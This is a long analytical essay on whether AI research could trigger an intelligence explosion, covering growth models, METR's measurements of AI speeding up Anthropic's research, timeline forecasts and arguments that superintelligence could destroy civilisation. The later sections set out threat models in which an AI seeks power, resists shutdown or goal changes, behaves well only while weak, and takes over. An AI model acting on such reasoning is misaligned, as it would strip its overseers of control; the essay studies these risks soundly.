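| −0.2 | 1.15 | 10 years | 50 years |

The paths start out similar but eventually differ enormously. An eightfold rise takes about 16 months on the fastest path and 21 on the slowest, so someone living through it could easily be unsure which path the world was on.

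Nobody expects A to become infinite after 46 months. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI improves in rounds, because someone or something has to design each system, train it and put it to work. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the length of a round the generation time. He proves that a true singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero, however large the gain from each round. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more. Ord finds it plausible that growth would accelerate until the rounds could get no shorter, continue at a very fast exponential rate, and then level off.

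### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

Researchers usually combine the two parameters into the ratio r = λ/β, the "returns to research effort". Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, explains r as the number of times software doubles when the total research put into it doubles. If AI does the research, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1.

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) found that ideas were getting harder to find in one field after another. Thorstad cites their figure for computer chips: between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteen-fold. A rough calculation suggests that this figure supports the case for an explosion, though people often use it as evidence against one. Chips doubled about 21 times in that period, while research effort doubled only a little over four times, which makes r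 about 5. If the chips had been doing the research themselves, every doubling would have supplied far more effort than the next one required. The calculation overstates the case for an explosion, because Bloom and colleagues counted spending on equipment as well as on people, and better software wouldn't provide more equipment. Still, it shows that a large fall in research productivity doesn't rule out runaway growth.

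The estimates for AI software are lower. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, concluded that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. A follow-up by Davidson and Houlden (2025), *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, modelled the speed-up in more detail. Both papers draw heavily on the same earlier estimates, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

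Chan and colleagues rely on a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI. Using the average values of λ and β, and assuming the first doubling takes 4.5 months, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would be ten times faster than today after about 17 months.

That calculation is less reliable than it looks. For two of the three subfields, the range of plausible values for r extends below 1, in one case down to 0.38. The average λ is 1.40, so doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress. Most versions of the model rule this out because researchers get in one another's way. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months instead of 17.

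The data have problems too, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Computing power grew rapidly throughout the period the estimates cover, so some of the progress attributed to research may have come from bigger computers, which would make r too high. But the estimates also mostly ignore improvements that developers make after the main training run, which would make r too low.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) questions whether enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. He thinks no number of first-year students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore distinguishes efficiency, which is how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing power, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all. If only efficiency improves, huge numbers of automated researchers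 end up waiting for people to do the remaining tasks, while improving only capability spreads the same computing power over more tasks.

An explosion requires returns above 1 for both capability and efficiency. Tadepalli estimates the returns at 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with a plausible range for efficiency of 0.45 to 2.52. He then ran simulations that sampled each input from its range of uncertainty, and 49% of them produced an explosion. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced one, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so the 49% mostly reflects uncertainty about this rate. The model also leaves out the possibility that research runs short of computing power for experiments or training, so the true chance could be lower.

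An explosion could also begin before AI does all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) find that for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computers, each one-point gain on an index of AI capability would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has recently raised it by about 9%, though this figure has been increasing. Their result is consistent with the more explosive forecast by Chan and colleagues, because that forecast describes what would happen after full automation.

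### Could a shortage of computing power stop it?

Automated researchers can think of new algorithms, but testing them takes computing power. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could already do the work of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI needed about as much computing power to run as today's systems. But all those researchers would have to share the same machines for their experiments, so a shortage of computing power could hold back runaway growth even if the number of researchers did not.

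Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. They collected figures on staff, wages and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers. If companies responded by using far more computing power per researcher, that would suggest that one can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution measures this response as the percentage change in the ratio of computing power to labour when their relative price changes by 1%. If it is above 1, extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power, but if it is below 1, computing power limits progress however many researchers are added.

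Whitfill and Wu's answer depended entirely on how they set up the calculation. When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, which makes an explosion possible if λ is larger than β. But experiments may have to grow with the models to stay informative. When they allowed for this by counting experiments at close to the full size of the leading models, the elasticity was about zero, which means more thinking would be almost useless without more experiments. An explosion could then happen only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, and in that case human researchers could have started one without AI.

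More efficient software doesn't remove this second obstacle. It reduces the computing power needed for experiments and for training the leading models by the same proportion. Companies then train bigger models, so a full-size experiment needs as much computing power as before. Automated researchers would need to get better at predicting from a small test how an idea will work at full size. People can already do this to some extent, and nobody knows how much better AI could be at it.

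Neither result deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company had always used a third as much computing for research as for training. If the true ratio changed over the decade, both results could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong. When they calculated computing costs differently, the elasticity in the first result fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They call that qualitatively similar, but their own theory predicts no explosion when the elasticity is below 1.

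Progress might also accelerate for a while and then run into something that AI can't speed up. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. For example, if software already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, even a superintelligence can only double that. They also warn that AI could improve quickly at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as making code run faster, without improving nearly as much at others.

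### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that intelligence will grow as explosively as the singularity hypothesis requires. He thinks its defenders have not met the burden of proof, though he does not claim an explosion is physically impossible.

Thorstad starts with the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Sustained hyperbolic growth is extraordinary, so predicting it takes much more than a story of how it might happen. A defender could reply that growth has accelerated before, as world population growth did until the 1960s, and that the claim is less extraordinary now that AI does part of the research. These replies make it unreasonable to dismiss an explosion, but they don't justify confidence that one will happen. Thorstad's principle is still a good objection to anyone who says, as Good did, that an explosion is certain.

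His second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. Replacing people with machines doesn't make the remaining ideas easier to find. Defenders reply that β measures this effect, and that the number of researchers also grows. Thorstad says that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many cycles. That is true, but the supply of automated researchers compounds too, so diminishing returns can't settle the argument until someone measures λ and β much more accurately.

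His third reason, bottlenecks, is the hardest to answer. If nine-tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the last tenth doesn't speed up, the whole process is only ten times faster. A defender can say that AI will take over more and more of the last tenth, which is what Tadepalli's capability condition requires. This may be right for tasks that people do now, but it is much less convincing for experiments that need scarce computers or for training runs that take time. Eth and Davidson suggest possible ways round both problems, but nobody has shown that they would work for long enough.

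Thorstad's fourth reason is that physical limits bring every growth process to an end. Transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chip factories cost billions of dollars. The defender can accept all of this, because better software doesn't need smaller transistors and there is little reason to think human brains are near the limit of what physics allows. Physical limits rule out infinite growth, but they leave room for machines far more capable than people.

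Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites research showing that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reserve modelling. The number of transistors on a leading chip grew 33-million-fold in fifty years, but it would be odd to say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

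Ord's paper contains a good answer to the part about games. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo scale, which is logarithmic. A gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, whether the player started as a beginner or a master. Steady gains in Elo therefore mean exponential gains in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, and neither description is more correct. A defender can also count automated researchers instead of measuring intelligence, since doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number that can run on the same hardware. But a version of Thorstad's point still applies, because nobody knows how much more research the extra copies would produce.

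Of the five reasons, the burden of proof and bottlenecks remain strong. Diminishing returns could favour either side. Physical limits and the slow growth of intelligence count against the most extreme versions of the theory, such as Bostrom's 18 months to infinity, but not against a rapid rise to well above human ability. Together with the 2026 estimates, this makes a software explosion a serious possibility, though nobody has good grounds to call it likely or unlikely.

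### Does the danger need an explosion?

Thorstad thinks that without an intelligence explosion it is much harder to argue that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. If machines improve slowly, other companies and governments have time to catch up, so a single system is less likely to gain control of the world. If the machines are less powerful, those who argue that AI is an existential risk have to explain how it could defeat humanity using ordinary means such as hacking, money and persuasion. And if they are a long way off, people can leave the problem to later generations, who will know more about it.

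He is right that these extra steps need arguments of their own. But the comparison is between an explosion and slow, distant progress, and there are many possibilities in between. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times faster and then never speeds it up again. The growth curve keeps its shape, so there is no runaway growth, but the world gets a decade of progress every year. Safety researchers, companies and legislatures would have a tenth of the time to deal with each new system, unless AI sped up their work as well.

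The same speed-up would turn a company's three-month lead over its nearest rival into a lead of two and a half years, measured by today's pace of progress. A fast jump would also remove the chance to learn from moderately dangerous systems before very dangerous ones arrive.

AI that was only as good as the best human experts could still run as millions of copies, work without rest and share what it learned immediately. That lead over people might be enough for it to get out of control if its goals conflicted with theirs and it had enough access to act on them. An intelligence explosion would make the lead bigger and leave less time to prevent it, but steady progress could also produce it.

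## Has the singularity begun?

Several leaders of AI companies said in 2026 that the singularity had begun or was close. AI has started to speed up AI research in at least one leading company. But people still direct that research, and nobody has shown that it would keep accelerating without them.

### Four claims and four meanings

On 20 May Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". Shivam's *AI singularity explained* reports that he described current AI agents as a dress rehearsal, so he thought the singularity itself was still to come. Elon Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" on X on 22 July and did not define the word. Three days later, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said much the same on a podcast. According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), he meant that AI could now improve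 itself. Altman had been more careful in a June 2025 essay, where he described a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement and distinguished it from AI that updates its own code without human help.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the fullest definition in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting in Bangkok. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, describes the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up, and says there is now convincing evidence that it has begun. This claim is about science as a whole and could be true even if no machine ever designed its successor. Clark's evidence was that AI had helped solve famous mathematical problems, designed viruses from scratch and operated laboratory equipment remotely. These examples show that AI can do frontier research, but they don't measure how fast science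 is moving. Clark also expected the general speed-up to come "in the coming years", which makes much of the claim a forecast.

Most of the researchers Business Insider asked about Altman's remark disagreed with it. Stuart Russell doubted that even Altman believed it, because Altman had recently said that AI might do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, replied that "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." Bostrom saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but thought it might be impossible to tell from the inside when the singularity began, just as someone falling into a black hole may notice nothing when crossing its edge. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* also quotes him comparing today's systems to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first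 day at the job", because they don't keep learning as they work.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", though in March he had said that AGI had effectively arrived. The two statements are compatible, because AI could match people without setting off runaway growth. The scientist Gary Marcus complained that the executives hadn't defined their terms, and argued that technology had not escaped human control because people could still switch AI off. He doubts that a singularity will come this decade. But his test would give poor early warning, since an intelligence explosion could be well under way before people lost the ability to stop it.

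Musk, Altman and Clark help run companies that sell AI, and Huang's company sells the chips it runs on. All four have a financial interest in the question, so the measurements are a better guide than their statements.

### How much of the work does AI do?

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Clark says that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in its first four years. But more code does not mean proportionately more progress. TokenFeed reports that Anthropic thought an earlier eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain. The 130 employees in a survey put the gain at fourfold, and the company believed the real gain was somewhat lower.

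In 2026, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap between coding activity and finished software. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Someone still has to decide what to build, check it and make it work with everything else. The study covered software in general, and AI research may be different, but the result is a reason not to measure progress by the amount of code.

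Anthropic also estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models did the rating. If they consistently overstated Claude's role, the 26% figure would be too high, but the rise could still be real unless newer models overstate it more.

The share of the work that Claude leads also shows little about which work it is. Claude could lead a quarter of the work and still depend on people for the most important parts. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, studied Anthropic from the inside in the autumn. In a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said one of METR's conclusions was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

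### How long a task can AI finish?

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. METR gives AI agents a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task's difficulty by how long it takes people. It then fits a curve to find the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. A 12-hour horizon means the AI has an even chance of finishing a task that would take a person 12 hours, though the AI may need far less time.

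The horizon was about four minutes for Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR published its latest version on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the horizon had reached about a working week for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year.

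The figures for individual models are very uncertain. METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and failed too few tasks to set an upper limit. METR has since added much longer tasks, but had to estimate how long people would take to do them.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about 16 hours by that standard, but only about 4 hours if it had to succeed 80% of the time. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. The tasks are also unusually tidy, since a computer can score them and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. These faults would make every horizon too long, but they would distort the doubling time only if the gap between tests and real work were growing.

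Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between AI's benchmark results and its performance on real work is growing. OpenAI and Google have published data on how well AI does the tasks that their own staff give it. From these data, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The task lengths estimated from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Some of the difference arises because METR measures task length by how long generally skilled programmers take, and an expert in the relevant area may be up to ten times faster. Even after correcting for a tenfold difference, the benchmark estimates would still be three or four times too long.

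Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. Staff may have given AI harder tasks as it improved, which would hide some of its progress. But this evidence deserves at least as much weight as METR's curve, because a company trying to automate its research needs AI that can do its researchers' actual tasks.

### Can AI choose what to work on?

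A shortage of computing power for experiments may limit runaway growth, so it matters whether AI can choose experiments well. A researcher who picks the right experiments learns more from the same computers. AI researchers call this skill research taste.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Compared with the best human attempt on each task, Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently. Jaffe and Sherburn also found that this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

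TasteVal is some of the strongest evidence that AI could ease the shortage of computing power. It set a demanding standard by comparing AI with the best expert attempt instead of the average one. But eight tasks are a small sample, and the experts may not have been as good as the leading researchers at AI companies. TasteVal also gave the model its research tasks, whereas senior researchers have to decide which problems deserve months of work.

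AI did worse in tests of broader judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong opinions. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and another human researcher would score an estimated 77%. METR's November update included a task in which models designed new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At the research group Epoch AI, Hong (2026) tried six models on the group's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

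AI's judgement may be improving, however. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher had chosen at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's success rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. People are most likely to have chosen badly at difficult points, so the test may favour Claude.

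AI's results also depend on how much people have already improved the thing it is working on, because progress is harder once the easy improvements have been made. On one of Anthropic's internal tests, Mythos Preview made training code about 52 times faster, compared with about four times for a skilled person. In July, METR tried a harder task, the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which volunteers had already cut the time needed to train a small language model from 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 on it. The two best gained about 1% and 1.5%, and METR estimated that people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1%. Newer models might do better.

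### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR's study of Anthropic is the closest anyone has come to measuring the feedback itself. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, and published its findings on 5 November. Its main evidence was an index of benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, including three unreleased ones. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing other evidence, METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before, and considered 1.3 to 3 times plausible.

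METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think these could explain why it had lasted.

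Outsiders can't check this reasoning properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. McCandlish said publishing it would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. The secrecy is sensible, but it means that accepting the 80% figure requires trusting METR. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think rising spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration, and METR ruled out only one of those inputs.

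Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two other weaknesses that METR acknowledged. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the overall improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But further automation could make future progress faster than the estimate suggests.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal polls, where users of the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had criticized the company for relying on a staff survey, partly because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Even if the employees were right about their own work, waiting for experiments and decisions could keep the company from moving 12 times as fast.

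Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company did not believe it had reached that point. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as thinking that Anthropic had now reached it. If AI multiplies the pace of progress by 1.7, that falls slightly short of doubling it, but the estimate is too rough to settle the question.

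### When might superhuman AI arrive?

The METR study changed some forecasts. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI automates its own development and reaches superintelligence in 2027. By the end of 2025 the group expected slower progress and had moved its date for superintelligence to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and they later raised this figure to about 75%.

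In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) returned to a forecast of 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive that year unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, the member of the group who expected the fastest progress had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

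Lifland and colleagues say that METR's study influenced them more than anything else. They used several methods to turn it and other evidence into dates:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Run the group's full model, keeping only versions in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
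| Extend the growth in how much each gain in capability speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's graph of how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend workers' own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of these methods depend on data from Anthropic or on METR's interpretation of that data. If the speed-up is smaller than METR thinks, several of the dates are too early.

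Even the group's fastest forecast in August gave less than a 4% chance that AI would make progress 1.7 times as fast by November. Lifland and colleagues look mainly for faults in their model, but when a very uncertain measurement is that surprising, it may be partly because the measurement is too high. METR's plausible range included a total speed-up of only 1.3, and AI's share of that would be smaller. It makes sense to move the forecast earlier, but by less than the central estimate alone would suggest.

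In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi takes roughly this view and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. Given this estimate and the evidence of weak judgement, 2027 is a serious possibility but not the expected date.

### What would a self-sustaining loop look like?

Fast progress led by people can produce the same headlines as the start of an intelligence explosion. If the supply of people and computers stopped growing, human-led progress would slow down, but a self-sustaining intelligence explosion would keep accelerating.

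| Observation | Seen by December 2026? |
|---|---|
| AI makes AI research faster | Probably, at Anthropic |
| AI's contribution grows with each new generation of models | Probably, but over too short a time to show a pattern |
| AI chooses important research problems and solves them without people | No, although it leads some projects under supervision |
| AI's gains extend to work that is hard to check | Only partly |
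| Progress keeps accelerating with a fixed number of people and computers | No, and nobody has been able to observe it because both are still growing |

AI companies could meet the first two conditions without starting a runaway process if the acceleration were only temporary. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent faster progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the study and had little confidence in that conclusion.

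The last observation in the table would be the most convincing, but it may come too late to be useful. In late July, over 1,100 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a statement asking governments to prepare ways to slow the development of the most advanced AI, for use if automated research began to compound faster than institutions could follow. The signers did not say this had happened. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", which is why they wanted governments involved.

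A government with such powers would still have to know when to use them. METR found the acceleration partly because it could see models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi accepts that someone who saw only public models could reasonably have argued that Mythos was a single jump and the underlying pace had not changed. Regulators who saw only released products could therefore miss the start of a self-sustaining loop, even if the company running it had the evidence.

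## Why would superintelligent AI destroy civilisation?

Even if AI research keeps accelerating and someone builds a superintelligence, it could be harmless. The classic case for catastrophe therefore adds two claims about goals, which Bostrom named in a 2012 paper. The first is that a superintelligence could have almost any goal. The second is that almost any goal would give it a reason to gain power and to stop people from switching it off.

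### Two claims about goals

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal (something a system pursues for its own sake). Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of a program that tries to lose at chess. More intelligence would make it better at losing. It might learn what people mean by "good" and "right", but that would not lead it to start winning or to fight poverty.

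Some people hope that any sufficiently intelligent mind would recognise moral truths and act on them, but Carlsmith thinks this is a bad reason to expect machines to end up with good goals. The orthogonality thesis implies that a superintelligence is not guaranteed to be kind, without giving any reason to expect it to be cruel, because the thesis only concerns what is possible in principle. Intelligence and decent goals could still go together in practice, particularly if companies train AI on human writing and want customers to like it.

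Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals make the same few things useful, such as survival, resources and freedom from interference. An AI whose goal is to find prime numbers and an AI whose goal is to run as many hotels as possible would both achieve more with extra computers and money, and neither could achieve anything after someone switched it off. The hotel AI would also have a reason to stop people from changing its goal to planting trees, because it would then run fewer hotels.

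If this is right, losing control of an AI would differ from an ordinary industrial accident. Carlsmith points out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. A capable AI whose goals conflicted with people's would resist their efforts to regain control.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

The starkest version of the case is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their argument has roughly six steps:

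1. Developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read its goals off those numbers.
2. Training a system to succeed at long, difficult tasks makes it pursue goals persistently and find ways round obstacles.
3. The goals it acquires will not be the ones its makers wanted. Evolution shaped people to seek out energy-rich food, and people then invented sweeteners with no calories.
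4. A superintelligence with such goals would have no use for people. They would be in the way, and they might build a rival superintelligence.
5. If it came to a conflict, the superintelligence would win.
6. Developers get only one real attempt. They can test safety methods on systems too weak to take over, but if the methods fail on a system that is strong enough, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake.

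Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. They want an international ban.

The first step describes today's AI accurately. The third is right that training gives developers imperfect control over an AI's goals, but evolution is a pessimistic comparison. Developers can, to some extent, examine an AI's internal workings and correct the faults they find, which evolution couldn't do with human brains. Evolution also produced parents who love their children, so some of the goals that training aims at can survive in a usable form.

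The fifth step only requires predicting who would win, not how. Some writers support it by comparing people to chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on humans. Carlsmith calls that comparison suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. People can also shape how AI develops, while chimpanzees could not shape human evolution.

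The sixth step is weaker if progress is gradual, because developers could learn from less dangerous systems. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a system may behave well only because it is still too weak to win, so its good behaviour would be weak evidence of how a stronger successor would behave. Gradual progress only partly removes this difficulty.

The fourth step goes from human defeat to human extinction, and many people who worry about AI don't go that far. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives a more general version, in which AI systems gain control of the future and direct it in ways that conflict with human welfare. Someone could accept that conclusion and still expect people to survive. Yudkowsky and Soares make a good case that building superintelligence with current methods would be reckless, but they don't justify being nearly certain that everyone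 would die.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Yudkowsky thinks that splitting a prediction into many steps and multiplying their probabilities usually produces a figure that is too low. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith knew of this criticism when he used the method in a 2021 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The report is about AI that makes plans, understands how power works, and outperforms the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones were true.

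| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look worth using | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
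| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave the third premise only a 40% chance because developers would be looking for bad behaviour, and would face lawsuits and public anger if they released a dangerous system. He also questioned how often AI would pretend to be safe. On the fifth premise, he noted that $1 trillion of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, far short of the defeat of humanity. Disasters on that scale might lead to product recalls, new laws or an international ban. For example, several countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents, and people have largely avoided human cloning for ethical reasons.

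In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the separate premises. AI has advanced so quickly since then that 65% now looks too low for the first premise. Treating that premise as certain would raise the product to about 8%, so a higher estimate requires raising the probabilities of later premises or counting disasters that the premises leave out.

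Multiplying the probabilities can hide a connection between the premises. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is hard to control. If it is, two kinds of failure are each 90% likely, and if it isn't, they are each 10% likely. Each failure then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying these gives a 25% chance of both. The correct answer is 41%, because both failures are more likely if AI is hard to control. Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, which should prevent this mistake. But estimating them requires vividly imagining that AI has already done $1 trillion of damage and then judging what would happen next, which is hard to do.

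The number of premises also affects the result, because people hesitate to call anything 99% likely and each extra premise therefore tends to lower the total probability. Ten premises at 90% each give 35%, and twenty give 12%. Carlsmith used three premises in another version and again got about 5%, but he had tried to keep his numbers consistent and was used to thinking in terms of the original six, so the agreement proves little.

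A catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, someone might build dangerous AI out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. *Eli's review of Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* objects more broadly that asking how people might avoid a catastrophe makes survival look like the default. It proposes asking instead how the world could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, which is much harder to achieve.

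A shorter calculation is not necessarily more accurate. Some events require many things to happen, and combining them into one premise makes that harder to see. When Carlsmith tried high and low values for his premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. He also suspected that detailed visions of the future like this one are generally wrong, and that having so many worried friends and colleagues had affected his judgement. His chain of premises is most useful for finding which premise two people disagree about.

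### What would have to go right?

*AI Survival Stories*, a 2025 paper by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four main ways humanity could survive the development of AI. Extremely powerful AI might prove too difficult to build (a technical plateau), or humanity might ban it (a cultural plateau). If powerful AI does arrive, its goals might not lead it to destroy humanity (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable any system that tried (oversight). Humanity needs only one of these to work, so the chance of destruction is the chance that all four fail.

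Cappelen and colleagues find problems with each story:

- A technical plateau has to stop more than superintelligence, because millions of human-level systems running the economy and controlling weapons might be dangerous enough.
- A ban has to overcome a race in which each developer collects the rewards while everyone shares the risk.
- Alignment does not require AI to be saintly, only to have no wish to destroy people. But AI and people could still compete for resources and control. And if an indifferent AI flew off into space and left people alone, companies would simply build another one that was more useful to them.
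- Oversight has to work for thousands of years, although the people, switches and monitoring systems that it depends on can all fail.

They illustrate the method with several imaginary observers. The last column below assumes that extremely powerful AI exists, so it leaves out the two plateaus, which would already have failed.

| Observer | Technical plateau works | Ban works | Alignment works | Oversight works | Chance of destruction | Chance once extremely powerful AI exists |
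|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% | 25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% | 30% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% | 72% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% | 81% |

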